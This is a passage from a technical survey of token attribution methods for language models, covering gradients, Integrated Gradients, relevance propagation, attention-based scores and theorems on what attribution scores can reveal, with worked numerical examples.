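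Log-probabilities flatten out in a similar way when a language model is confident. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, point out that the gradient of a token's log-probability approaches zero as its probability approaches 1. The slope with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − P, which is 0.08 for the film review's 0.92 and 0.001 for a probability of 0.999. This shrinkage applies equally to all the words in the context, so it doesn't change their ranking for a single prediction. But it distorts comparisons between predictions, and it gives little weight to the words behind the most confident tokens when a whole answer is scored. Explaining the logit instead of the log-probability avoids this particular problem.

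### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients so that flat regions would not hide an input's effect. The method travels in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here x_i is one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Adding the results for all the numbers in an embedding gives the token's score. For the function that flattens out, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the input's score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the function's output.

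Integrated Gradients also treats interactions differently from gradient times input. An example is f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The slope for x₁ is x₂, and the slope for x₂ is x₁. Both slopes are 1 at the input, so gradient times input gives each number a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients instead averages each slope along the path from zero to the input. Both slopes rise steadily from 0 to 1 along that path, so each number gets a score of ½.

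The classifier for "not bad" contains such a product. Its four outputs fit the formula −z₁ − 3z₂ + 5z₁z₂, where z₁ is 1 if "not" is present and z₂ is 1 if "bad" is. If the classifier also followed this formula for values between 0 and 1, the two methods would give these scores:

| Function and input | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
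| Rising to 1, then flat, at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −z₁ − 3z₂ + 5z₁z₂ at (1, 1) | 4 and 2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 |

The scores in the last row match those from leave-one-out and Shapley values respectively, which treat the interaction in the same two ways. The match with Shapley values fails for some functions, such as the earlier example min(x₁, x₂). Still, the disagreement over the sign of "bad" clearly has little to do with whether an analyst removes words or computes slopes.

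In practice, a computer adds up slopes at a finite number of points. In the product example, Sundararajan and colleagues' formula gives each input 0.55 with 10 steps and 0.505 with 100. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more steps if they don't. This check can reveal an inaccurate sum but not a poorly chosen path. The path is a concern for text because almost none of the points between a zero embedding and a word's embedding correspond to a word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, describes a variant that bends the path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words.

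### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's value of 4 came from contributions of 6 and −2, the first input gets 6/4 of the unit's relevance and the second gets −2/4. The shares add up to the unit's relevance, so in the simplest case the tokens' scores add up to the output.

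Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores can depend on how a network is built even when its behaviour is the same. Their example uses two networks that give identical outputs for every input:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. If LRP leaves the constant out of the division, the first network's inputs score 1.5 and −0.5, because their contributions of 3 and −1 total 2. In the second network, the constant is inside the first unit, which has a value of 2, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The difference in LRP's scores is a serious objection for someone disputing an automated decision, since the decision would have been the same under either network. It matters less to an engineer who wants to follow one network's computation.

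Transformers, the design behind current language models, add a difficulty. Their attention layers use a softmax to turn raw scores into weights, and each weight depends on all the raw scores together, so there are no separate contributions to divide in proportion. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the softmax with a straight-line approximation around its actual values. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, adopt the same rule. The credit that a token receives through it depends on

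attention weight × (the token's value vector − the average value vector)

where a value vector is the information that an attention head would copy from that token, and the average uses the attention weights. If a token carries exactly what the head is already getting on average, it earns nothing this way, which makes sense because paying it more attention would change nothing. The approximation also leaves a constant that absorbs a little of the relevance in each layer, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

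Jantsch and colleagues start with W_y, the target token's list of output weights, and carry it back through the network to the embeddings, adjusting it at every layer. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the adjusted list. The method separates two routes, content (the information that the network moves around) and control (the attention scores and gates that set how much of it moves). Each route gets half the credit by default, but the split can be changed. On a factual-completion task, their token scores worked best with 50% to 70% of the credit on content, while scores for the network's internal components needed far more on control.

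The method takes one forward and one backward pass. Scoring a set of reading-comprehension examples took 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for DePass, which carries each token's contribution forward separately. But because the method attributes only the logit of the chosen output, it misses words that make that output more probable by lowering the logits of other outputs. If a word in the film review lowered the logit for "neutral" and didn't change the logit for "positive", it would make "positive" more probable but still score zero.

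### Splitting the final hidden state by token

Oh and Schuler split the model's final hidden state into one vector for each input token, plus a remainder that comes from the network's constants. Much of a transformer is addition and multiplication, which are easy to split. For the rest, they take the attention weights and the normalisation scale from the actual run, and replace each activation function with its tangent line at the input it received. Together, the vectors and the remainder add up exactly to the hidden state, and multiplying them by the output weights splits the logits in the same way.

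To score a token, Oh and Schuler subtract its contribution from the logits, recompute the probabilities, and measure how far the log-probability of the next word falls. Suppose two words could come next, with logits of 2 and 0, and one context token contributes all of the 2. The first word has a probability of 0.88. Without that token's contribution, both logits are 0 and the probability is 0.5, so the token scores log₂(0.88/0.5), or about 0.82. One forward pass gives the contributions of every token.

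Here, "exact" means that the parts add up to the whole. Deleting a word from the text would not necessarily subtract its part. In "not bad", for example, "not" helps set the attention weights and activation slopes used to compute the part credited to "bad", and the calculation leaves these unchanged even when it subtracts the part credited to "not". In a small OPT model with about 125 million parameters, the scores correlated only weakly with both gradients and attention weights, so they don't simply duplicate either measure. Negative scores were much rarer than positive ones, and Oh and Schuler found no easily interpretable relationship between the tokens that received negative scores and the predicted word.

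### Are attention weights influence scores?

Attention weights need no extra calculation. They are positive and add up to 1, and plotted over a sentence they look much like a map of which words mattered. Researchers disputed whether they actually show this. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that the dispute mostly concerned simple classifiers known as BiLSTMs. A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state hᵢ for each word. A single attention layer gives each state a weight αᵢ, and the classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average, Σ αᵢhᵢ.

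*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested the first point with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, agreement with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In a simpler network, where each hidden state depended only on its own word, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Much of the low agreement in the BiLSTM is probably because its state at each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on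 a position is not the same as a high weight on the word there.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. One review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, close to fully negative. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. They concluded that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible, but this does not follow, because the network's state at "was" may carry information from "waste". Highlighting words by attention can therefore mislead readers, since the highlighted word may not be the one that supplied the information.

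Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the second experiment. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each text. The average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is hardly surprising that other weights can reproduce that number. Attention might also offer one explanation among several.

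They also proposed other tests, the first of which set all the attention weights equal. For classifying news topics, this lowered F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960. They argued that such datasets can't settle the question because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, equal weights lowered F1 more, from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test they trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. On one sentiment dataset the copies attended to much the same words, but on hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis they differed so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had produced looked less remarkable.

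Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained entire models to make the usual predictions with unusual attention. They succeeded, though the weights were less extreme than the hand-set ones. To find out whether these alternatives were as good as the originals, they imposed various sets of weights on a simple network that read each word in isolation:

| Weights imposed | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentiment (sentences) | Sentiment (film reviews) |
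|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model with unusual attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network on every task, so they are not arbitrary. The unusual weights usually did much worse, but on the anemia task they did just as well, which is an exception to Wiegreffe and Pinter's general conclusion. The test shows that the weights pick out words useful for the task, but it doesn't measure influence, because a model can pick out such words without depending on them in the way the weights suggest.

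Current language models have hundreds of attention heads across dozens of layers, so it is less obvious which weights to use. The simplest choice is to average them all. Another is attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information back to the input. On a reading-comprehension test with Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues deleted high-scoring tokens and, separately, kept only those tokens. On their combined measure, average attention scored 72.4, Integrated Gradients 61.6 and rollout 28.9. Average attention can therefore do well on a modern model, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* found that it performed quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

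### Learning from attention, and changing it

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes that some heads are informative and others are not, and that removal experiments can reveal which. Its method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a piece of text s by

score(s) = Σ θ × (the attention that the head pays to s while writing the answer)

with the sum running over all the heads. Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to the number that an answer quotes and 0.1 to "the", while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads puts "the" ahead, 0.40 to 0.35. With coefficients of 1 and 0, the number wins by 0.6 to 0.1.

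For each of 2,000 example texts, AT2 blocks the model's attention to a random set of tokens 32 times, each time recording how probable the original answer remains. It then chooses the coefficients whose scores best predict those results. This training takes about 64,000 forward passes but is done only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate fitted separately to each answer with many runs, even for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions also worked on other tasks.

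This largely settles the old dispute for practical purposes. Attention contains evidence about influence, but it has to be calibrated against interventions first. An AT2 score predicts the effect of removal from how the model behaved on other texts, so it may be wrong about a text in which the attention heads play unusual roles.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues intervene on attention directly. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number to each input token's raw attention scores, using the same number in every head and layer. It then searches for the adjustments that make a chosen output token most probable, with a penalty that shrinks adjustments that do little to raise that probability. The final adjustments are the influence scores.

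ABO therefore measures how much extra attention to a word would help the output, which can differ from how much the word contributed. In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues gave a model three conflicting passwords. The model favoured the first, but as they raised attention to the second, the second password's probability rose from about 14% to 40% and it became the answer. In another, a model got a percentage problem wrong because it overlooked the word "remaining", and extra attention to that word corrected the answer. With the correct answer as ABO's target, "remaining" would presumably score high even though the model had almost ignored it. The two quantities should differ less for an output the model did produce, but even then a high score identifies a useful place to intervene without establishing what drove the output.

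### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues observe that most gradient methods explain a single number, such as one token's logit, while a generative model produces probabilities for its entire vocabulary. For example, when Llama-3.2 3B translated a difficult line of Dante, it spread its probability over several ways to begin the phrase. A score for the word it chose would explain only one of them.

Their framework uses the Jacobian J_t, a table of slopes that shows how each number in the final hidden state responds to each number in token t's embedding. The influence score is ‖vᵀJ_t‖, where v is a direction in which the hidden state might move. The choice of v determines what the score explains:

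| Variant | Direction v | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The output weights of a chosen token | That token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction that changes the probabilities most | The whole set of next-token probabilities |
| Temperature Scope | The direction in which the hidden state already points | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is the L2 norm of the logit's gradient. Fisher Scope is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the change between two sets of probabilities. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can only rise from there, so its slope at the real input is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, which they can calculate from the output probabilities without another pass through the network. Temperature Scope relies on the fact that lengthening the hidden state multiplies all the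 logits by the same factor. If two logits are 2 and 0, the first word has a probability of 0.88, and doubling both logits raises it to 0.98.

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English, using six models with up to four billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero embeddings and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best Scope beat the best established method by a statistically significant margin. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

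Choosing the best of three Scopes after seeing the results gives them an advantage, but that doesn't fully explain their lead. Fisher Scope alone had a better average than the strongest established method in 11 of the 12 settings, though several of the leads were small. With Llama-3.2 1B on last words, for example, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, gradient times input −1.28 and random deletion −0.26, where lower is better.

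Fisher and Temperature Scopes did this without being given the correct token, which suggests that one likely prediction and the whole set of probabilities often depend on the same words. All three variants use a norm, so their scores have no sign. The scores also describe only small changes around the real input. Liu and colleagues report high scores for some of the earliest tokens in a text, which they attribute to transformers' known tendency to direct attention there regardless of content.

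### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine attention, curvature and removal in one score for each token:

score = gate × (½ × curvature + ½ × masking effect)

Like rollout, the gate follows attention back through the layers from the predicted token. It also accounts for the size of the value vectors, since attention to a vector near zero passes on almost nothing. The gates sum to 1 across all tokens. The curvature term estimates how quickly the slopes change as the token's embedding changes. The masking effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

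Curvature can reveal influence where the slope is zero, as it does for x² at x = 0. It doesn't help with the function that rises to 1 and stays flat, because at x = 2 the curvature is also zero. It helps little in Pramanik and colleagues' own example, log(1 + eᶻ) for very negative z, where the slope and the curvature are both about 0.000045 at z = −10. Their formula uses only the curvature within a single token's embedding, although they say the term captures interactions. For x₁ × x₂, that curvature is zero for both inputs. In these cases, only the masking effect can detect any influence.

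The gate can then greatly reduce how much the masking effect adds to a token's score. Suppose one token has a masking effect of 2 and a gate of 0.01, and another has a masking effect of 0.1 and a gate of 0.4. If curvature is zero for both, they score 0.01 and 0.02, so the second token ranks higher although masking it changes the predictions far less. HETA also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a masked run for every token as well as the curvature estimates. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, Pramanik and colleagues computed curvature in only the last six layers.

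HETA scored far above nine other methods on tests that alter the input according to each method's influence scores and measure how the predictions shift. In one test with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, HETA got 10.3 and the next best method got 2.05. HETA should have an advantage on such tests because it already measures how masking shifts the predictions.

Its other main evidence comes from 2,000 texts. Pramanik and colleagues made each one by placing an irrelevant story passage before a science passage that answers a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words that support each answer, and the words both marked became the labels. Pramanik and colleagues sometimes call these human annotations, but no person made them. Agreement with the labels shows that the scores fall on words two other models marked as evidence, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The reported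 results are also hard to interpret. The measure subtracts the story's share of the score from the science passage's share, so it can't exceed 1, yet HETA's results range from 4.25 to 5.10. And since the science passage always comes second, nearer the question, a method that simply gave higher scores to later text would also do well.

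## Mathematical results on what the scores can tell

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are popular partly because their scores have proven properties. For example, the scores add up to the change in the output, and Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit that satisfies a certain list of conditions. These proofs describe the scores, but a reader needs to draw conclusions about the model from the scores. Since 2022, researchers have proved several theorems about when such conclusions are justified, and most of the results are discouraging. Many of the theorems concern continuous inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, so applying them to words requires care.

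### The axioms behind Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing credit satisfies four axioms. The credit adds up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal credit, and a player who never makes a difference gets none. The fourth axiom is linearity, in the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026):

φᵢ(αv₁ + βv₂) = αφᵢ(v₁) + βφᵢ(v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ give the outputs of two models for every set of words, and α and β are any two numbers. For example, if a developer averages the outputs of two classifiers, each word's score for the combined classifier must be the average of its scores for the two original classifiers.

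*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values make intuitive sense mainly for additive models, where each input makes its own separate contribution. In one of its examples, each of d inputs gets a score of f(x)/d, whatever its own value. A product can behave this way. If three independent inputs each average zero, their expected product is zero until all three are known, so the last input revealed accounts for the whole output. Shapley values average over every order of revealing the inputs, so each input gets a third of the credit. Inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all score ⅓. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why anyone should expect importance to be additive when inputs interact. It also asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?"

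Lundberg and Lee claimed that SHAP is the only method with three particular properties, which don't include equal credit for equal contributions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a counterexample using the product x₁x₂x₃, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline that is nearly always 0. Shapley values give each input ⅓, but a method that gives all the credit to the third input also has the three properties. The uniqueness proof therefore fails unless equal credit for equal contributions is also required.

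*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a decisive input has a Shapley value of zero, while an input of no use for explaining or overturning the prediction has the largest value. A decisive word can also score zero in a two-word review. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 for an empty text, 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and +1 for "not bad". Adding "bad" first lowers the output by 1 and adding it second raises the output by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet deleting "bad" from the review changes the output from +1 to 0. The axiom about players who make no difference requires a word with no influence to score zero, but a zero score doesn't show that a word has no influence.

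A model can depend on a suppressor variable, which has no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one measurement is a signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. The second carries no information about the signal by itself, but a good model subtracts it from the first to recover the signal. Another objection, from *Explainable AI needs formalization*, is that Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients give suppressor variables non-zero scores. This objection is less convincing, because such a score is faithful to the model. It would mislead only someone who used it to learn about the world instead of the model.

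### Identical scores for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, went beyond individual counterexamples. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They use "linear" in a narrower sense than Shapley's axiom. If a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, f(x) = Σ f_j(x_j), then input j must get the score it would get if f_j were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that score:

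score of j = f_j(x_j) − the average of f_j over the baseline

The baseline can be one reference input or a whole distribution of them. Nothing in the formula refers to how f_j behaves close to the input. Take a model with a single input, x = 0, and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1:

| Function | Slope at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 0 |
| f(x) = −x | −1 | 0 |
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
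| x up to 0.2, then a line of slope −5.25 | 1 | 1 |
| x up to 0.2, then a line of slope 7.25 | 1 | −1 |

Of the first three functions, one rises, one falls and one stays flat, yet all three score 0. The last two both equal f(x) = x below 0.2, but one scores 1 and the other −1.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof works like the last two rows. It starts with any behaviour near the input and any score, and constructs a model that has both. The model has the chosen behaviour inside a small interval around the input and continues as a straight line outside it, with the slope set so that the baseline average produces the chosen score. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have the same score, so no one can tell them apart from the score alone.

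The theorem concerns tests that use scores to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. A test's guaranteed success rate on rising models is its lowest success rate on any of them, and its guaranteed rate on falling models is defined the same way. If the scores are complete and linear, these two rates cannot add up to more than 1. Guessing without the scores already reaches that total, either by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or by always answering "rises" (1 + 0). The two main conditions are that some of the baseline lies outside the interval of interest and that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

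A plain gradient, by contrast, shows whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. This is little help with words, because replacing one word with another is never an arbitrarily small change.

Since the theorem is about worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out how often scores have the wrong sign in a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They found that at x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. For n = 2 and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

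This result is stated with only the condition that the baseline average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1, but it also depends on the average of x being zero, which the proof assumes. A baseline fixed at 0.75 satisfies the stated condition for n = 2, but the signs then differ only about 2.5% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and chess positions, and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They checked these judgments by moving each input by up to 10% of its range in both directions and rerunning the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better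 on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image results may be partly due to treating each pixel as a separate input, since one pixel rarely matters much.

None of these tests used text, and they left out categorical inputs such as words. The proof also assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues note that it could extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. That extension would cover questions about replacing a word with various other words. If a word can only be present or absent, however, the construction cannot include the extra line. In that case, for a model that adds up separate contributions, a complete and linear score exactly equals the effect of removing the word.

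Once words interact, Shapley values run into the same trouble even with words that are only present or absent. Compare the classifier from the leave-one-out example with a second one:

| Text | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | 3 |
| bad | −3 | 1 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 |

For both classifiers, "not" has a Shapley value of +1.5 and "bad" has a value of −0.5. But deleting "bad" from the review lowers the first classifier's output by 2 and raises the second's by 2.

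Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and someone wants to detect an output change of 0.01 as the input moves by up to 0.05. Their formula for the success rate of n random queries gives 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries succeed 92% of the time. When ten inputs vary together, a success rate of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Questions about words can take far fewer queries. Two runs of the model are enough to find out whether deleting one word changes one output, though finding out whether the word matters in general takes many texts.

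### Attention averages where an additive model would add

Using scores to predict the effect of removing several words treats the model as additive, at least near the text in question. For example, if two words score 2 each, people often expect that removing both will lower the output by 4. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers are badly suited to being treated as additive.

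The proof uses a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect". In an additive model, F = b + Σ w(tᵢ), every copy adds the same weight w to a starting value b. An attention layer instead takes a weighted average, with weights that sum to 1. Each of k identical copies gets a weight of 1/k, so the average is the same vector for any k. If w("perfect") is 2 and b is 0, an additive model outputs 2, 4 and 6 for one, two and three copies, while attention outputs 2 every time. A one-layer transformer therefore cannot reproduce an additive model, unless that model's output is constant or depends only on the first token.

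Extra layers make no difference, because every position still holds the same vector after the first layer, whatever the length of the text, and the same then holds for each later layer. This is also true of generative models, where each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The fifth copy, for example, averages five identical vectors.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which real transformers use to mark each token's place in the text. With them, the copies are no longer identical. Leemann and colleagues argue that later parts of the network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which is more than a network of reasonable size could learn. That argument is informal and shows at most that a transformer can't be additive on all texts, so it could still be nearly additive on the texts people write.

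The special token that BERT usually puts at the start of a text also breaks the pattern. If this token has a value of 0 and gets as much attention as each word, the attention output is 1 for one copy of "perfect", 1.33 for two and 1.5 for three, so each added copy raises the output by less.

Leemann and colleagues experimented on unmodified models with positional embeddings. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts with a vocabulary of ten words, where each word added a fixed amount to the log-odds of the label. Simple fully connected networks learned this rule fairly well, and on texts that repeated the word "perfect", their outputs rose with each extra copy. The transformers' outputs barely changed. Each "perfect" should have had a SHAP value of 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, as expected if a nearly fixed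 total were divided among more copies. These repetitive texts were very unlike the random mixtures in the training data, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary writing.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model called SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and an importance s:

F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

A token's value is the output for that token alone, and its importance determines how much weight that value gets when other tokens are present. Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2, "the" has a value of 0.4, and their importances give "perfect" three times the weight of "the". Together they produce (3 × 2 + 0.4)/4 = 1.6. "The" is mildly positive by itself, but removing it raises the output from 1.6 to 2, and a single score could show only one of these facts.

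Leemann and colleagues measured fidelity by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each method's scores to predict the change in output. The version of SLALOM that they fitted to such deletions had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, a form of LRP. SLALOM has an advantage because it gives each token two numbers, but this doesn't fully explain its better fit. On the artificial data, an additive model with about 15 times as many parameters as SLALOM matched the transformers less well.

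SLALOM can't represent "not bad" either. Its output is always an average of the tokens' values, so if "not" alone gives −1 and "bad" alone gives −3, the phrase's score must fall between −3 and −1, but the first classifier gives it +1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023) measure how much error such interactions make unavoidable in word-level scores in *Sum-of-Parts*. For every subset of the inputs, they compare the true output with the sum of the scores, then add up the errors. For the first "not bad" classifier in the table, the total error is at least 5, the size of the interaction, whatever scores the two words are given. You and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total error for functions made of two overlapping products, and in their calculations this bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs.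 The number of subsets also doubles with each new input, so the total error can grow exponentially even if the average error does not.

Scoring groups of inputs instead of individual inputs can remove the error entirely. You et al. prove that m groups are enough for a function that is a sum of m products. But the groups have to match the interactions between inputs, and one still has to find those groups.

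### When an explanation rules anything out

A weaker demand on a score is that it should narrow down the model's predictions on other inputs at all. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, whose current version dates from November 2026, turn this into a definition:

1. The reader starts with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees.
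2. The prediction at an input x₀ rules out every function with a different output there. The remaining functions form the set F_predict.
3. The explanation rules out every function that would have had a different explanation at x₀. What remains is F_explain.
4. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, F_predict can produce a pattern of outputs that F_explain cannot. Such samples must have a probability above zero.

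An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it rules nothing out and is therefore uninformative. For gradients and SHAP, the answer depends on what the reader already knows about the model:

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; functions with limited slopes that can change arbitrarily fast; all polynomials | linear functions; functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
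| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one for each input | decision trees of limited depth |

Gradients fail because functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, x + 0.001 sin(5000x) and x − 0.001 sin(5000x) both stay within 0.001 of the line f(x) = x, but their slopes at zero are 6 and −4. One can give a function any slope at x₀ by altering it only in a region around x₀ too small to contain any of the sampled inputs. A limit on how fast the slope can change prevents this, because a different slope at x₀ then changes the function throughout a neighbourhood.

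SHAP depends on a larger part of the function, namely its overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with x₀. A deep enough tree can still produce any outputs on a finite sample by using tiny regions that avoid all the inputs that matter to SHAP. The result for sums of trees is surprising because SHAP recovers each input's exact contribution at x₀, measured from that input's average contribution. But if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, nothing can be inferred from this about the contribution of a slightly different value.

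For the same broad classes, Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative. This matters when people average the absolute SHAP values over the data and discard the features with small averages, a common practice that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes. However, the theorem concerns what someone can rule out with certainty, and many explanations might still make some functions much less likely than others.

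Günther and colleagues treat only tabular data and leave text to future work. Their argument about SHAP relies on the fact that two random points with continuous values almost never share a value, whereas words recur across texts. If a classifier added up contributions from words, an accurate score for "great" in one review would apply to every other review containing "great". Their definition of "informative" would also need changing. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so a large enough random sample has a tiny chance of including them all. Under the current definition, almost any score that ruled out something about real texts would therefore count as informative.

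One of their examples carries over better to language models. Two inputs are always equal in the data, so all the real data points lie on a diagonal, but SHAP also evaluates the function away from it. For functions that are constant on each square of a grid, changing the function's values off the diagonal can change the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data. Texts with masked words are much like these off-diagonal points if users never submit them. A word's score can then depend heavily on outputs the model never produces in ordinary use.

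### Worst cases and trained models

These theorems cover every function that a model could represent, and training doesn't specifically favor functions that make the scores misleading. A neural network can follow the line f(x) = x up to 0.2 and then drop steeply, but the proofs don't show that training would produce such a network. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this and say their theory does not rule out that the training data or the learning algorithm could help. Their experiments show that the failure also occurs in trained networks. But those networks were small, and the questions were about small changes to numerical inputs, so the results don't show that scores for language models are generally no better than guesses.

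Scores can do much better when the method measures what the reader wants to know, as when ContextCite picked out hidden instructions that had hijacked an answer. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem and close to the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose, because ContextCite repeatedly queries the model with parts of the input deleted. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging, where a false lead does little harm. They worry more about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect reliable conclusions.

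Restrictions on the model can restore some of the missing information. A SHAP explanation of a shallow tree is informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow, and a gradient is informative if the reader knows it is stable around the input. A model designed by You and colleagues has a restriction built in. It makes a separate prediction from each of several groups of tokens and adds up the weighted results. Each group's contribution is therefore part of the model's actual calculation, although an ordinary neural network still makes the prediction within each group.

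A large language model comes with no comparable guarantee about how fast its output can change. Any true limit would have to be loose, because a single "not" can reverse an answer, and a loose limit may not settle even a simple question. In both classifiers with the same Shapley values, for example, deleting one word never changes the output by more than 4. Someone who knew this limit and the Shapley values still couldn't tell whether removing "bad" would raise or lower the output, but could find out by running the classifier on "not".

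## Experiments in which the influential words are known

Running the classifier on "not" answers a question about one review. To learn how far to trust a method's scores in general, researchers need models whose influential words they know in advance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that human annotations alone can't provide this knowledge. Researchers therefore either train a model on texts with planted words that determine the label, or build a network that follows a rule they choose.

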